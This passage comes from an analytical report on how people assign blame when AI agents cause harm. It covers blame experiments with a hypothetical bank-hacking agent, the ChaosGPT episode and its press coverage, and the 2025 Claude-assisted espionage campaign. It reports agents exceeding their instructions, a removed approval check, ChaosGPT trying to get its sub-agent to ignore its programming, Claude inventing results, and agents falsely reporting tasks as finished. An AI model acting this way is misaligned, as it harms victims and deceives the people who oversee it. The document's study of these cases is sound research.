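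The comparison is also weakened by the lack of random assignment. Participants who read the role-swapped versions were recruited separately and were about seven years older on average. Other experiments give mixed results. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* reports three studies with 628 people, using cases from driving, medicine and the military. In the first two, participants gave more blame to whoever had violated a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* asked 298 people about AI and human therapists. Carro and Lagnado describe the judgments of the two as relatively similar. They also cite an agricultural experiment in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

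### Adding the developer and dividing the agent

A newspaper reader might blame the company that built the agent rather than Paul or the agent itself, and the fourth experiment gave participants that option. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, participants read that the developer's own tests had shown the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and that the developer had released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, they read that the developer had done too little security testing, and that Henry had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

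The fifth experiment instead divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. The table compares the blame scores from both experiments with those from the earlier ones.

| What participants read | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not mentioned |
| The same, with a developer who ignored test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
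| The same, with the AI in two parts | 92.9 | Model 48.1, tool 49.7 | Not mentioned |
| Henry asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not mentioned |
| The same, with a developer who tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| The same, with the AI in two parts | 28.2 | Model 69.9, tool 79.3 | Not mentioned |

When Henry had asked only for money, participants blamed the developer more than the AI and far more than Henry. Adding the developer also seemed to lower Henry's blame, from 49.7 to 36.4, without much effect on the AI's. Part of that drop may be due to a change in the story, which mentioned Henry's political campaign in the second experiment but not in the fourth. Henry's score was 45.0 in the first experiment, which also left out the campaign.

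The result is encouraging because only the developer, of the three, can change how the AI is trained. People who blame developers might therefore support a remedy that fits Paul's case even if they know nothing about training. However, participants had read that this developer fell short of accepted standards, so the experiment doesn't show how they would judge a company that tested its agent carefully and still missed the problem.

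The results for the two parts of the AI are less encouraging. When Henry had not asked for a crime, participants blamed the tool somewhat more than the language model, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. If the aim is to find the source of the behaviour, the model should get more of the blame, because it holds the habits that training produces and it directed the tool to hack the bank. The participants' answers are partly understandable, since they also read that the tool had taken the money "autonomously". Still, people who blame the tool would probably want to limit what agents can access, which could reduce the damage from a misaligned agent but would leave it misaligned.

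### How much the results can support

Groups of 50 to 80 people are large enough to detect the biggest effects, such as the 37-point fall in Henry's blame when the AI chose the means, which is several times the margin of error. They are too small to show that two results are the same. The AI's blame rating was 73.7 when Henry asked for money and 73.2 when he asked for nothing, but the ratings varied so much that a true difference of about 11 points in either direction would also fit the data.

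All five experiments used the same story, in which the victims of the crime were a bank and its clients, and nobody was injured. People might judge an agent differently if it had shut down a hospital's computers.

The wording also pushed participants towards certain answers. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, participants saw him described as "a malicious user". In the version where he asked only for money, they read that the AI "took the initiative", and language like this may itself lead readers to see a machine as the cause. Some of the shift in blame could therefore come from the labels rather than the facts. A better test would list Henry's exact request and the AI's actions without commenting on either.

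The most important limitation is that participants had no reason to doubt the facts. They read that "investigations confirmed" what had happened, and that a review of Henry's earlier conversations supported his account of his motives. Early news reports of a real theft would seldom be so clear. If Paul told the police that he had only asked his agent to make some money, they might not believe him, because Marta would say the same. Carro and Lagnado measured how people assign blame once they know who decided what, whereas the misattribution hypothesis is mainly about what people assume when they don't know.

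Carro and Lagnado also note that someone who orders an AI to hack a bank might be running a security test, and that the AI might know this. They suggest specifying such details in future experiments. Those experiments would help show how people judge staged demonstrations, including whether they blame the tester for something the AI chose to do.

### A harmful goal with means chosen by the AI

None of the five experiments includes a user who gives the AI a harmful goal and leaves it to find the means. Henry either orders the break-in or wants something harmless. The experiments therefore don't cover cases like ChaosGPT, whose operator told it to destroy humanity without saying how.

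Carro and Lagnado conclude that when a person and an AI both intend a harm, people hold the person more responsible. By that rule, ChaosGPT's operator should get more blame than ChaosGPT, as Henry did when he ordered the break-in. But they also argue that people hold an AI more responsible when it seems more autonomous. ChaosGPT had to make its own plans, so it should get a higher blame rating than the 47.4 that participants gave an AI following detailed orders. The operator and ChaosGPT could both get high ratings, because the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

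The result would help show what the public learns from such stories. If people blamed almost nobody but the operator, a story like ChaosGPT's would probably teach them little about what an agent might do without being asked. If they also blamed the AI heavily, the story might make them more willing to believe that agents can be dangerous, as the rival hypothesis predicts. But they might also misattribute the harm in the other direction, concluding that the AI had wanted to destroy humanity when a person had given it that goal.

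Even with this version added, the experiment would not test the misattribution hypothesis, because each participant read only one story. To test it, researchers could have half the participants first read about a criminal who used an agent to rob a bank, and the other half read about something unrelated. Everyone would then read the same unexplained report of a theft by Paul's agent and suggest a cause. Afterwards, the researchers could reveal what Paul had actually asked the agent to do and ask again, to see whether any participants still suspected a criminal.

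### Mock jurors who seldom blamed the AI

In an experiment with mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much less willingness to blame AI. They asked 199 Americans to each judge two of four invented lawsuits. In every case, someone had lost $100,000 and was suing both the user of an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. Participants divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. The researchers excluded judgments from people who had failed a check on the case details, leaving 389. Only 97 of these judgments (24.9%) gave the AI any fault, and 36.3% of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases.

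The figure varied a great deal from case to case:

| Case | What the AI did | Judgments giving the AI any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss plan | Wrote a safe diet with a medical warning, to which a friend added fasting | 9.5% |
| Fake kidnapping | Made one of several fake voice recordings, any of which a scammer might have used | 15.6% |
| Data loss | Deleted another business's files while fixing a website | 37.1% |
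| Leaked manuscript | Memorised an unpublished novel and reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |

In the data-loss case, which is the most like Paul's, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server is full, assumes old ordering and delivery data are no longer needed, and deletes them without asking. Most of the files belong to his neighbour's electronics shop. In more than 60% of the judgments, people assigned the AI no fault, even though nobody had requested the deletion.

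Several differences help explain why Henry's AI got so much more blame. Two of the lawsuits gave people little reason to blame the AI, since a doctor testified that the diet was safe and the police couldn't tell which recording the scammer had used. All four harms were also unintentional. The AI that deleted the files made a careless assumption, whereas Henry's AI chose to commit a crime. Finally, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the cases so that the victims contributed to their own losses. The shop owner, for instance, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

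Participants also answered a different question, about legal fault. Before seeing the cases, they had to learn three tests for it: whether someone had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would otherwise have been unlikely, and whether the harm was foreseeable. A person may feel that an AI is to blame but doubt that it can fail to take "reasonable care" in the legal sense. The cases named only the user and the company as defendants, which could have further discouraged participants from blaming the AI. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they may have taken the legal instructions more seriously than most people would.

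Making the shares add up to 100% also lowers the numbers. In the experiment with the careless developer, the average blame scores were 36.4 for Henry, 68.5 for the AI and 82.2 for the developer, which convert to shares of 19%, 37% and 44%. Because 37% is still well above zero, the scoring method can't be the main reason three-quarters of the jurors' judgments cleared the AI completely. The legal instructions and the kinds of harm seem more likely reasons, but the two studies differ in too many ways to measure how much each mattered.

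Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, giving the author 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another spread it across the author, the company and the user, roughly in proportion to their shares. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

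Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user. Many of these people may only have scaled up their remaining numbers to reach 100%. After adjusting for that, 26 of the 95 judgments that could be rescaled still shifted blame from the company towards the victim or the user.

This could matter outside the courtroom. A police report that lists only human suspects also leaves the AI out. Its readers might blame Paul more than they otherwise would because they would be choosing only among the people listed, even if they had never heard of Marta and did not think he was a criminal.

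### Blaming the AI without understanding training

Someone who gives Henry's AI 80 out of 100 for blame may know that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, or may think that the AI was greedy, or that it was faulty like a broken toaster. Her rating would not show which of these she believed. Carro and Lagnado asked participants to explain their answers and sorted the explanations into categories such as intent, autonomy, capability and moral character, but had no category for training. They also left training out of their stories, so participants had little reason to bring it up.

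Comments from two of the mock jurors show that how much people blame an AI is a poor guide to how well they understand its behavior. One gave the AI only 20% of the fault for reproducing the manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that" confidential material should stay private. The other gave the AI 65% for deleting the shop's files without checking, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. The first juror came closer to explaining why an AI might misbehave, despite blaming it much less.

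Surveys suggest that many people have mistaken ideas about how AI works. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 65% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. Yet 41.5% agreed that it "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. At least 7% of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

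The belief that AI only follows orders, if taken literally, rules out Paul's theft. Anyone who holds it must conclude that somebody told the agent to steal, and would misattribute the theft even without reading a story about a criminal. But some respondents may have meant something looser, such as that humans build and program these systems.

More hopefully, only 14.9% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI makes things up only when someone "uses it in a bad way", and 48.7% disagreed. Most respondents therefore didn't blame this common AI failure solely on misuse. Experience may help, because 53.3% said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Very few people have similar experience of agents causing serious harm, such as breaking into a bank.

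Knowledge of how AI systems learn is patchier. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said that it reads huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. 45% thought AI responds to a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. A person who thinks programmers write all the rules will naturally suspect that one of them wrote a bad rule, by mistake or on purpose.

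Using AI more doesn't seem to correct such mistakes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49%.

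A model can learn to write from books and websites without learning to rob banks, so the right answer to the Searchlight question would not fully explain why Paul's agent committed the theft. A reader would also need to know about reward hacking.

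## ChaosGPT: an agent told to destroy humanity

On 5 April 2023, an anonymous YouTube user posted a video of about 25 minutes in which an AI agent tries to destroy humanity. The user had named the agent ChaosGPT and given it that goal. The agent did little more than run some web searches and post a few tweets, but news outlets from California to India covered it. Many Americans believe that AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and this story would give them little reason to change their minds.

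### How the agent worked

ChaosGPT ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards had released six days earlier. His company, Significant Gravitas, described the program on its *Auto-GPT* page as chaining together a language model's "thoughts" to achieve whatever goal the user set.

A language model only produces text, so Auto-GPT carried out the actions that the model picked. The user typed in a name, a description and up to five goals, and Auto-GPT sent these to one of OpenAI's models. The model replied under the headings "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism", which Futurism copied from the video. It also picked an action, such as a web search. Auto-GPT ran the search and sent the results back to the model, which picked another action, and so on.

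The model could not remember earlier steps by itself, so Auto-GPT saved notes in files and fed them back when needed. It could also start a sub-agent, a separate conversation with another model that handled part of the work.

*Auto-GPT* normally required the user to approve each action. ChaosGPT's user switched on "continuous mode", which removed that check. The software's instructions advised against this mode, warning that the AI might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise.

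### What ChaosGPT did

The user described ChaosGPT as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. According to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023), the list in the video also gave motives for the first and third goals: the AI saw humanity as a threat to itself and the planet, and it enjoyed chaos.

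The fullest account of what followed is Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). ChaosGPT began by planning to find the most destructive weapons available. It searched Google and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

Next, ChaosGPT started a sub-agent to research weapons further. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming, but the sub-agent still refused, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

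According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT also concluded that it would need more power before it could get such a bomb. It decided to manipulate people through Twitter, but only by legal means. None of the five goals mentioned obeying the law, so this restriction must have come from the model's training or from instructions built into Auto-GPT.

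One tweet called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. When Vice published its article, the account had two tweets and 19 followers. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, counted more than 119,000 views of the video and over 400 likes for the tweet quoted above within a week. On 9 April the account started trying to recruit internet personalities.

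It is uncertain how much of this the agent did alone. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that nobody knew who ran the Twitter account, or whether the AI really did. The first tweets match decisions shown in the video, but a person could have typed the later ones. The user's intentions are also unclear. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of AI agents and chatbots, allows that the whole thing may have been a joke.

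### Six news reports

To describe the case accurately, reporters had to explain that a person chose the goal and the agent chose how to pursue it. Journalists handled this differently in six early reports, which are far too few to represent all the coverage. The six are the Vice and Inquirer Technology articles, Hawkins's (2023) *AI bot tweets out plan to ‘eliminate’ humanity* for the technology site BGR, Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?*, Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, and an NTD article that retells a Fox News story.

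| Report | User's instruction in the headline? | User's instruction in the text? | Does the agent "want" destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Yes | Yes | No, it "complied" with a request |
| Inquirer Technology | No | Yes | Yes in the headline, but the text denies that it has motives |
| Hawkins | No | Barely: a user turned on continuous mode and set it to complete "its tasks" | In effect: the headline gives it the aim of saving Earth |
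| Outlook Business | No | Not plainly: the text lists the goals without saying who wrote them | Left open: the text calls its intentions unclear |
| Republic World | No | Yes | In effect: it is "on a quest" |
| NTD | No | Yes | In effect: it "aims to" destroy humanity |

Four of the six articles state plainly that a user told the agent to destroy humanity, but only one of the headlines mentions this instruction. People who saw only the headlines would mostly have thought the AI came up with the idea, which is misattribution in the reverse direction.

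Continuous mode caused some of the confusion. Hawkins wrote that turning it on "triggered" the tweet, although the mode only removed the need for approval. NTD described the warning about the mode as the bot's reply to its programmer, but it was a standard Auto-GPT message. Dataconomy (2023) went much further and told readers that if someone asked ChaosGPT for a poem, it might empty their bank account instead. This invented example is a vivid picture of misalignment and resembles Paul's theft, but ChaosGPT did nothing of the kind.

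Even coverage that got the facts right could draw an unsound lesson. Inquirer Technology corrected its own headline by explaining that ChaosGPT was merely following its user's commands, then concluded that AI is a tool people can use for morbid experiments or for good. ChaosGPT's goal did come from its user, but the general conclusion doesn't account for an agent like Paul's. The misattribution hypothesis predicts this kind of reasoning, though we can't infer from one journalist's article that readers reasoned the same way.

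Vice avoided the problem by adding a paragraph about a different danger that AI theorists had long worried about, an AI that kills everyone as a by-product of something innocuous, such as making as many paperclips as possible. None of the other five reports drew this contrast. A story about misuse can therefore introduce people to misalignment if the writer knows the difference and has room to explain it.

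### Did the stated goal matter?

ChaosGPT also started an argument among people who already knew the difference. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the agent too stupid to get very far. Its author still felt a "visceral fear" of AI destroying humanity for the first time while reading the agent's plans, and recommended the experience to others.

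One commenter replied that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than Auto-GPT with instructions to make cookies. On this view, the danger comes from pursuing any goal hard enough. An agent told to make as many cookies as possible would benefit from gaining money and influence and from preventing anyone from switching it off, so it might adopt these as sub-goals and harm people who got in the way. Another commenter accepted this but said that an agent would have made a stronger impression if it had arrived at destroying humanity while pursuing some other objective.

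The cookie argument is true of agents in April 2023 only in the sense that neither agent could do much damage. The stated goal did affect what ChaosGPT did, since it looked into nuclear bombs, which an agent told to make cookies would have had little reason to do. The argument is more plausible for a far more capable agent, but even then a harmful goal adds to the danger, because the agent would be looking for ways to hurt people from the start.

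ChaosGPT concluded that it needed more power, but this does little to support the argument, because the user had already told it to establish global dominance, manipulate people and attain immortality. These are extreme versions of the sub-goals that a cookie-making agent is supposed to develop unprompted. Because the user wrote them into the instructions, we can't tell whether the agent would have come up with them itself. A better test would be to give it a harmless goal and leave the other four lines blank.

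Two months later, another Auto-GPT user accidentally came closer to that test. Neidle (2023), a British tax lawyer, asked the program to find and list advisers who were marketing certain tax avoidance schemes. It did so, and then decided to report its findings to the UK tax authority. It spent about half an hour trying to do this through Twitter and failed, largely because Twitter had closed the necessary interface to outside programs.

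*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, cites this as a real example of an AI pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The evidence is weak because Neidle described a single run and could not remember his exact instructions. He recalled telling the program that he was investigating the advisers, which may have made a report to the authorities a likely next step. Auto-GPT's loop may also have contributed, because it kept prompting the model for another action after the useful work was done. Still, the agent did something significant that its user had not requested, which ChaosGPT never clearly did.

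Neidle's case supports the second commenter's view that a harmless goal makes a better lesson in misalignment. It also shows why that lesson is hard to get across, since Neidle called the story nerdy and undramatic, and many people would approve of what the agent tried to do. The second commenter also remembered an agent that was given the goal of making paperclips, recognised the dangers and started researching AI alignment instead. The commenter worried that this example would mislead people into thinking such agents come with good ethics built in. With the agents of 2023, a harmless goal could easily have produced a more reassuring video than ChaosGPT's.

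### What a reader could learn

Most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time. ChaosGPT's clearest lesson was that a short program could turn the model behind such a chatbot into an agent that made plans and acted on them. The video also gave a fairly accurate picture of the agent's limits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that ChaosGPT could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

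The case also showed that somebody will try to misuse AI agents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* used ChaosGPT to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that if anyone can use a dangerous technology, safety depends on the least responsible person who has it. Suppose a million people have access to a powerful agent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of telling it to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them will is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. ChaosGPT appeared within a week of Auto-GPT's release, so the real odds of someone giving the order, at least as a stunt, were evidently high.

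The case was much less informative about misalignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* uses it as an example of an assistant that behaves in a misaligned, power-seeking way for "exogenous" reasons, meaning that the cause lay outside the system, in the user's instructions. The video could show viewers what a power-seeking AI might look like, but not how training could produce one.

The sub-agent's refusal came closest to a lesson about training. Hawkins credited it to protections that stop OpenAI's models from responding to violent requests, and readers of the article would have come away thinking that the protections had worked. But ChaosGPT was itself running on an OpenAI model, and according to The Decoder it was GPT-3.5, the same kind of model as the sub-agent. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse such requests, yet ChaosGPT had accepted the role of a power-hungry AI and was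 planning to use the weapons that the sub-agent refused to research. The training had failed in one of the two conversations, which is more worrying than anything ChaosGPT tweeted and concerns the developer's methods as well as the user's behaviour.

### Reassurance from a failed attempt

Many people found ChaosGPT funny. A member of an Auto-GPT chat group posted the video and wrote that it was not funny, but Vice's reporter disagreed. Futurism called the human motives behind the experiment worrying, but said it was refreshing to see the program "come up so short". Hawkins also called the failure reassuring, though he wondered what a more advanced bot might manage. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer wrote that he was not scared because most critical systems have passwords and the agent was no better at breaking in than an ordinary hacker. He compared the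 agent to an internet troll.

These were reasonable judgments about that agent, but people risked applying them to later agents. ChaosGPT failed because it was incompetent, and good safeguards had little to do with it, so its failure was no evidence that a competent agent would be safe. The flood-plain managers Tversky and Kahneman described made a similar mistake about floods.

*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that this could happen repeatedly. It discusses an "AI scientist" that removed a time limit from its own code. The coding tool involved works by showing a model an error message and asking for a fix, which makes the behaviour less alarming than it sounds. Each early case has a similarly dull explanation, so people may get used to behaviour they once agreed would be a sign of danger. The essay presents this only as a possibility that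 can't be ruled out, and has no data on public reactions.

Not everyone was reassured. The LessWrong post, for example, predicted that watching agents think would change public opinion. The same video could produce either reaction, depending on whether viewers paid more attention to the agent's goal or to how badly it pursued it. Nobody seems to have surveyed viewers before and after, so we don't know which reaction was more common.

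### How agents have changed

Agents improved more slowly than some people expected in 2023. In a later comment on the LessWrong post, its author gave two main reasons. Models were poor at reasoning step by step until developers trained them specifically for it, and agents struggled to read web pages until they could process images. Auto-GPT had neither advantage. It ran an existing chat model in a loop and relied on the model to keep track of its plan.

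The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had far more freedom than ChaosGPT, with email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using them, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The 11 case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the computer system. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. ChaosGPT had failed to corrupt even its own sub-agent, but in this study unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

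Some of these failures began with a person trying to cause trouble, so not all of them are examples of misalignment. Researchers also designed the study to look for problems, so it is a poor measure of how often they occur. But it shows that an agent can now do real damage without being told to destroy humanity.

ChaosGPT could not hack, but newer agents can, and this is easier to demonstrate than any gain in the other abilities it lacked. In the security exercises that Anthropic reassessed in September 2026, its models got into the systems of real organisations. The programmer who trusted in passwords was right about ChaosGPT, but his argument no longer applies to the best agents. Malicious users have already directed agents in real attacks.

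## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got into companies and government agencies, whereas ChaosGPT had only run a few searches and posted a few tweets.

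### What the people decided and what Claude did

The operators targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on hacking and the sorting of stolen data. It based this estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second.

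People made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, but the operator made the decision to attack.

The 80–90% figure also seems to leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimates that the hacking would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

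Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How the story changed

The public accounts that followed fit the pattern Kasperson and colleagues described. Fortune (2025) reported that AI had done 80–90% of the work in the attack, omitting the word "tactical". Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote in a letter to the National Cyber Director that Claude had executed 80–90% of the operation "without any human involvement". Anthropic may have encouraged such readings, because its report also called the attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

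Some accounts also described the victims differently from Anthropic. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of breaches. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee referred to about 30 US targets, but Anthropic had described targets in multiple countries. These changes made the attack sound bigger or more relevant to American readers, but they didn't change who was to blame.

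Some headlines and images were more ambiguous. Axios' headline *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) could be read as describing an attack by a Chinese AI, although Claude is American. Live Science's headline *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* named human culprits, but the article's illustration showed a robot peeping out of a computer monitor.

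Many security researchers doubted the account or wanted more evidence. Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical details privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often humans had intervened or where the model had gone wrong.

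This dispute was mainly about how much Claude had done by itself. A sceptic who thought Claude had done less would hold the hackers more responsible, so neither side had much reason to discuss how Anthropic had trained the model.

The link to China was also open to question. As evidence for it, Klein cited the choice of targets, similarities to earlier Chinese operations and the hackers' office hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. But even if Anthropic had named the wrong country, people had still picked the targets and approved the break-ins, so it was largely correct to blame bad actors.

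### What lawmakers wanted to do

Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also blamed a bad actor, but he meant Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into passing rules that would disadvantage open models.

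In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) blamed Chinese state hackers, who it said had "manipulated" Claude, and credited the company with a central role in stopping them. At the December hearing, members of both parties treated China as the main culprit (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Two Democrats, Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner, attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Magaziner also thought that a request to look for security weaknesses should have been flagged immediately, and asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards.

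| Who | Main cause named | Remedy | Would it help with Paul's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude | Better detection, shared warnings, AI for defenders | Partly, because these could catch or block an agent whoever sent it |
| Murphy | Unregulated AI | Tougher regulation | It depends on the rules |
| Hassan and Ernst | Foreign adversaries using autonomous AI | A federal response | Perhaps, by limiting the damage |
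| Thanedar | China and other hostile states | Chip controls, shared warnings | Chip controls would not |
| Magaziner | China, and weak safeguards | Chip controls, minimum standards | Standards might, if they covered more than refusing bad requests |

Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. He also supported chip controls, arguing in his written testimony that the company had been able to catch the hackers only because they had needed an American model. He asked for more government testing of models too, mainly of their capabilities. A capability test could show that Paul's agent could rob a bank, but not that it was inclined to.

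The hearing came closest to discussing misalignment when Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, described research on the Chinese model DeepSeek, which wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects unwelcome to the Chinese government. Coates said this might be an unintentional result of the training data. It was a good example of training producing harmful behaviour that a user had not requested, but he presented it as a reason to be wary of foreign models. He proposed requiring software suppliers to disclose where their models came from. Nobody asked whether American models might have comparable faults.

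Another member, Morgan Luttrell, asked whether the attackers were still "sleeping inside the program". Graham had already explained that nobody had broken into Claude. When he repeated that the hackers had not infiltrated Anthropic, Luttrell apologised. One confused question proves little, but it is easy to explain an AI's wrongdoing by imagining an intruder hidden in the software.

### Did the coverage teach anything about misalignment?

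Unlike ChaosGPT, the campaign showed that agents could do real damage. That should make Paul's theft easier to believe, as the rival to the misattribution hypothesis predicts. The story also didn't stop politicians from blaming a model later. Senator Cantwell (2026) described an OpenAI model as having broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already disclosed the cause, so her remarks don't show what she would have assumed without being told.

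Claude's habit of inventing results, which neither Anthropic nor the hackers wanted, was the part of the campaign that could teach the most about misalignment. The House Homeland Security Committee mentioned the habit in its letter, and Graham described it in his written testimony, but no member asked about it at the hearing. The invented results were easy to take as good news because they slowed the attackers down.

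CyberScoop came closest to drawing the lesson when it noted that the hackers, like any other users, needed experts to check Claude's output. An honest customer has the same problem when an agent reports success after failing. Whether Claude's false reports count as misalignment depends on their cause. Claude may have been mistaken, which Shah and colleagues would put in a separate category, or its training may have rewarded answers that looked successful. Anthropic called the problem hallucination and did not explain what in the training had caused it.

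### Is a model that helps a malicious user misaligned?

The case for "no" starts with the usual definition of misalignment. Paul's agent was misaligned because it did something that neither Paul nor its developer wanted, whereas Claude's operators wanted the break-ins. Graham testified that they had also deceived Claude into believing that the work was ethical security testing. Real security firms ask for similar work every day, and a model that always refused would be of little use to them. A locksmith who opens a house for a convincing impostor has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't show that he wants to help burglars.

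Betley and colleagues' experiment supports this answer too, because the models they had trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

The case for "yes" gives more weight to the developer's intentions. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and Claude helped spies anyway. If an aligned model is one that does what its developer was trying to train it to do, Claude was not aligned in this case. Claude also did not stop the campaign; automated monitoring flagged it, and human investigators took over. Working on 30 targets for the same spies is harder to excuse than working on one, but different copies of Claude worked on different targets, so it may be more accurate to judge each copy as having met the spies once.

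Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since one side counts the user's wishes and the other doesn't. It is more useful to ask what Claude could have worked out from the information it had. If the lie was good enough to fool a careful professional, more training in good conduct would do little, and the remedy is to check who the users are and monitor what they do. But if Claude had strong signs that the targets had not agreed to a test, and carried on because its training favoured finishing the job, the same fault could lead an agent to rob a bank for an honest customer like Paul.

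The public evidence does not show which of these happened. Easterly complained that Anthropic had published no prompts, which are needed to help establish what Claude had been told. Anthropic's later experience is a reason not to dismiss the second possibility. After the security exercises that reached real systems, the company first stressed its models' mistaken belief that everything was simulated, and later blamed their recklessness. Those incidents had no malicious user, so they don't show what went wrong in 2025, but they suggest that a model can be both mistaken and reckless.

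### What changed in 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each from 0 to 100 for how much concern it deserved, and the espionage group scored 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

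Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the overall risk zero. Guru and colleagues instead add scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. They give the example of an inexperienced user whose coding agent accidentally produces a working cyberweapon. In a simplified illustration, Paul's theft might score 0 for malicious intent, 8 for the agent's contribution and 9 for the damage. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 17.

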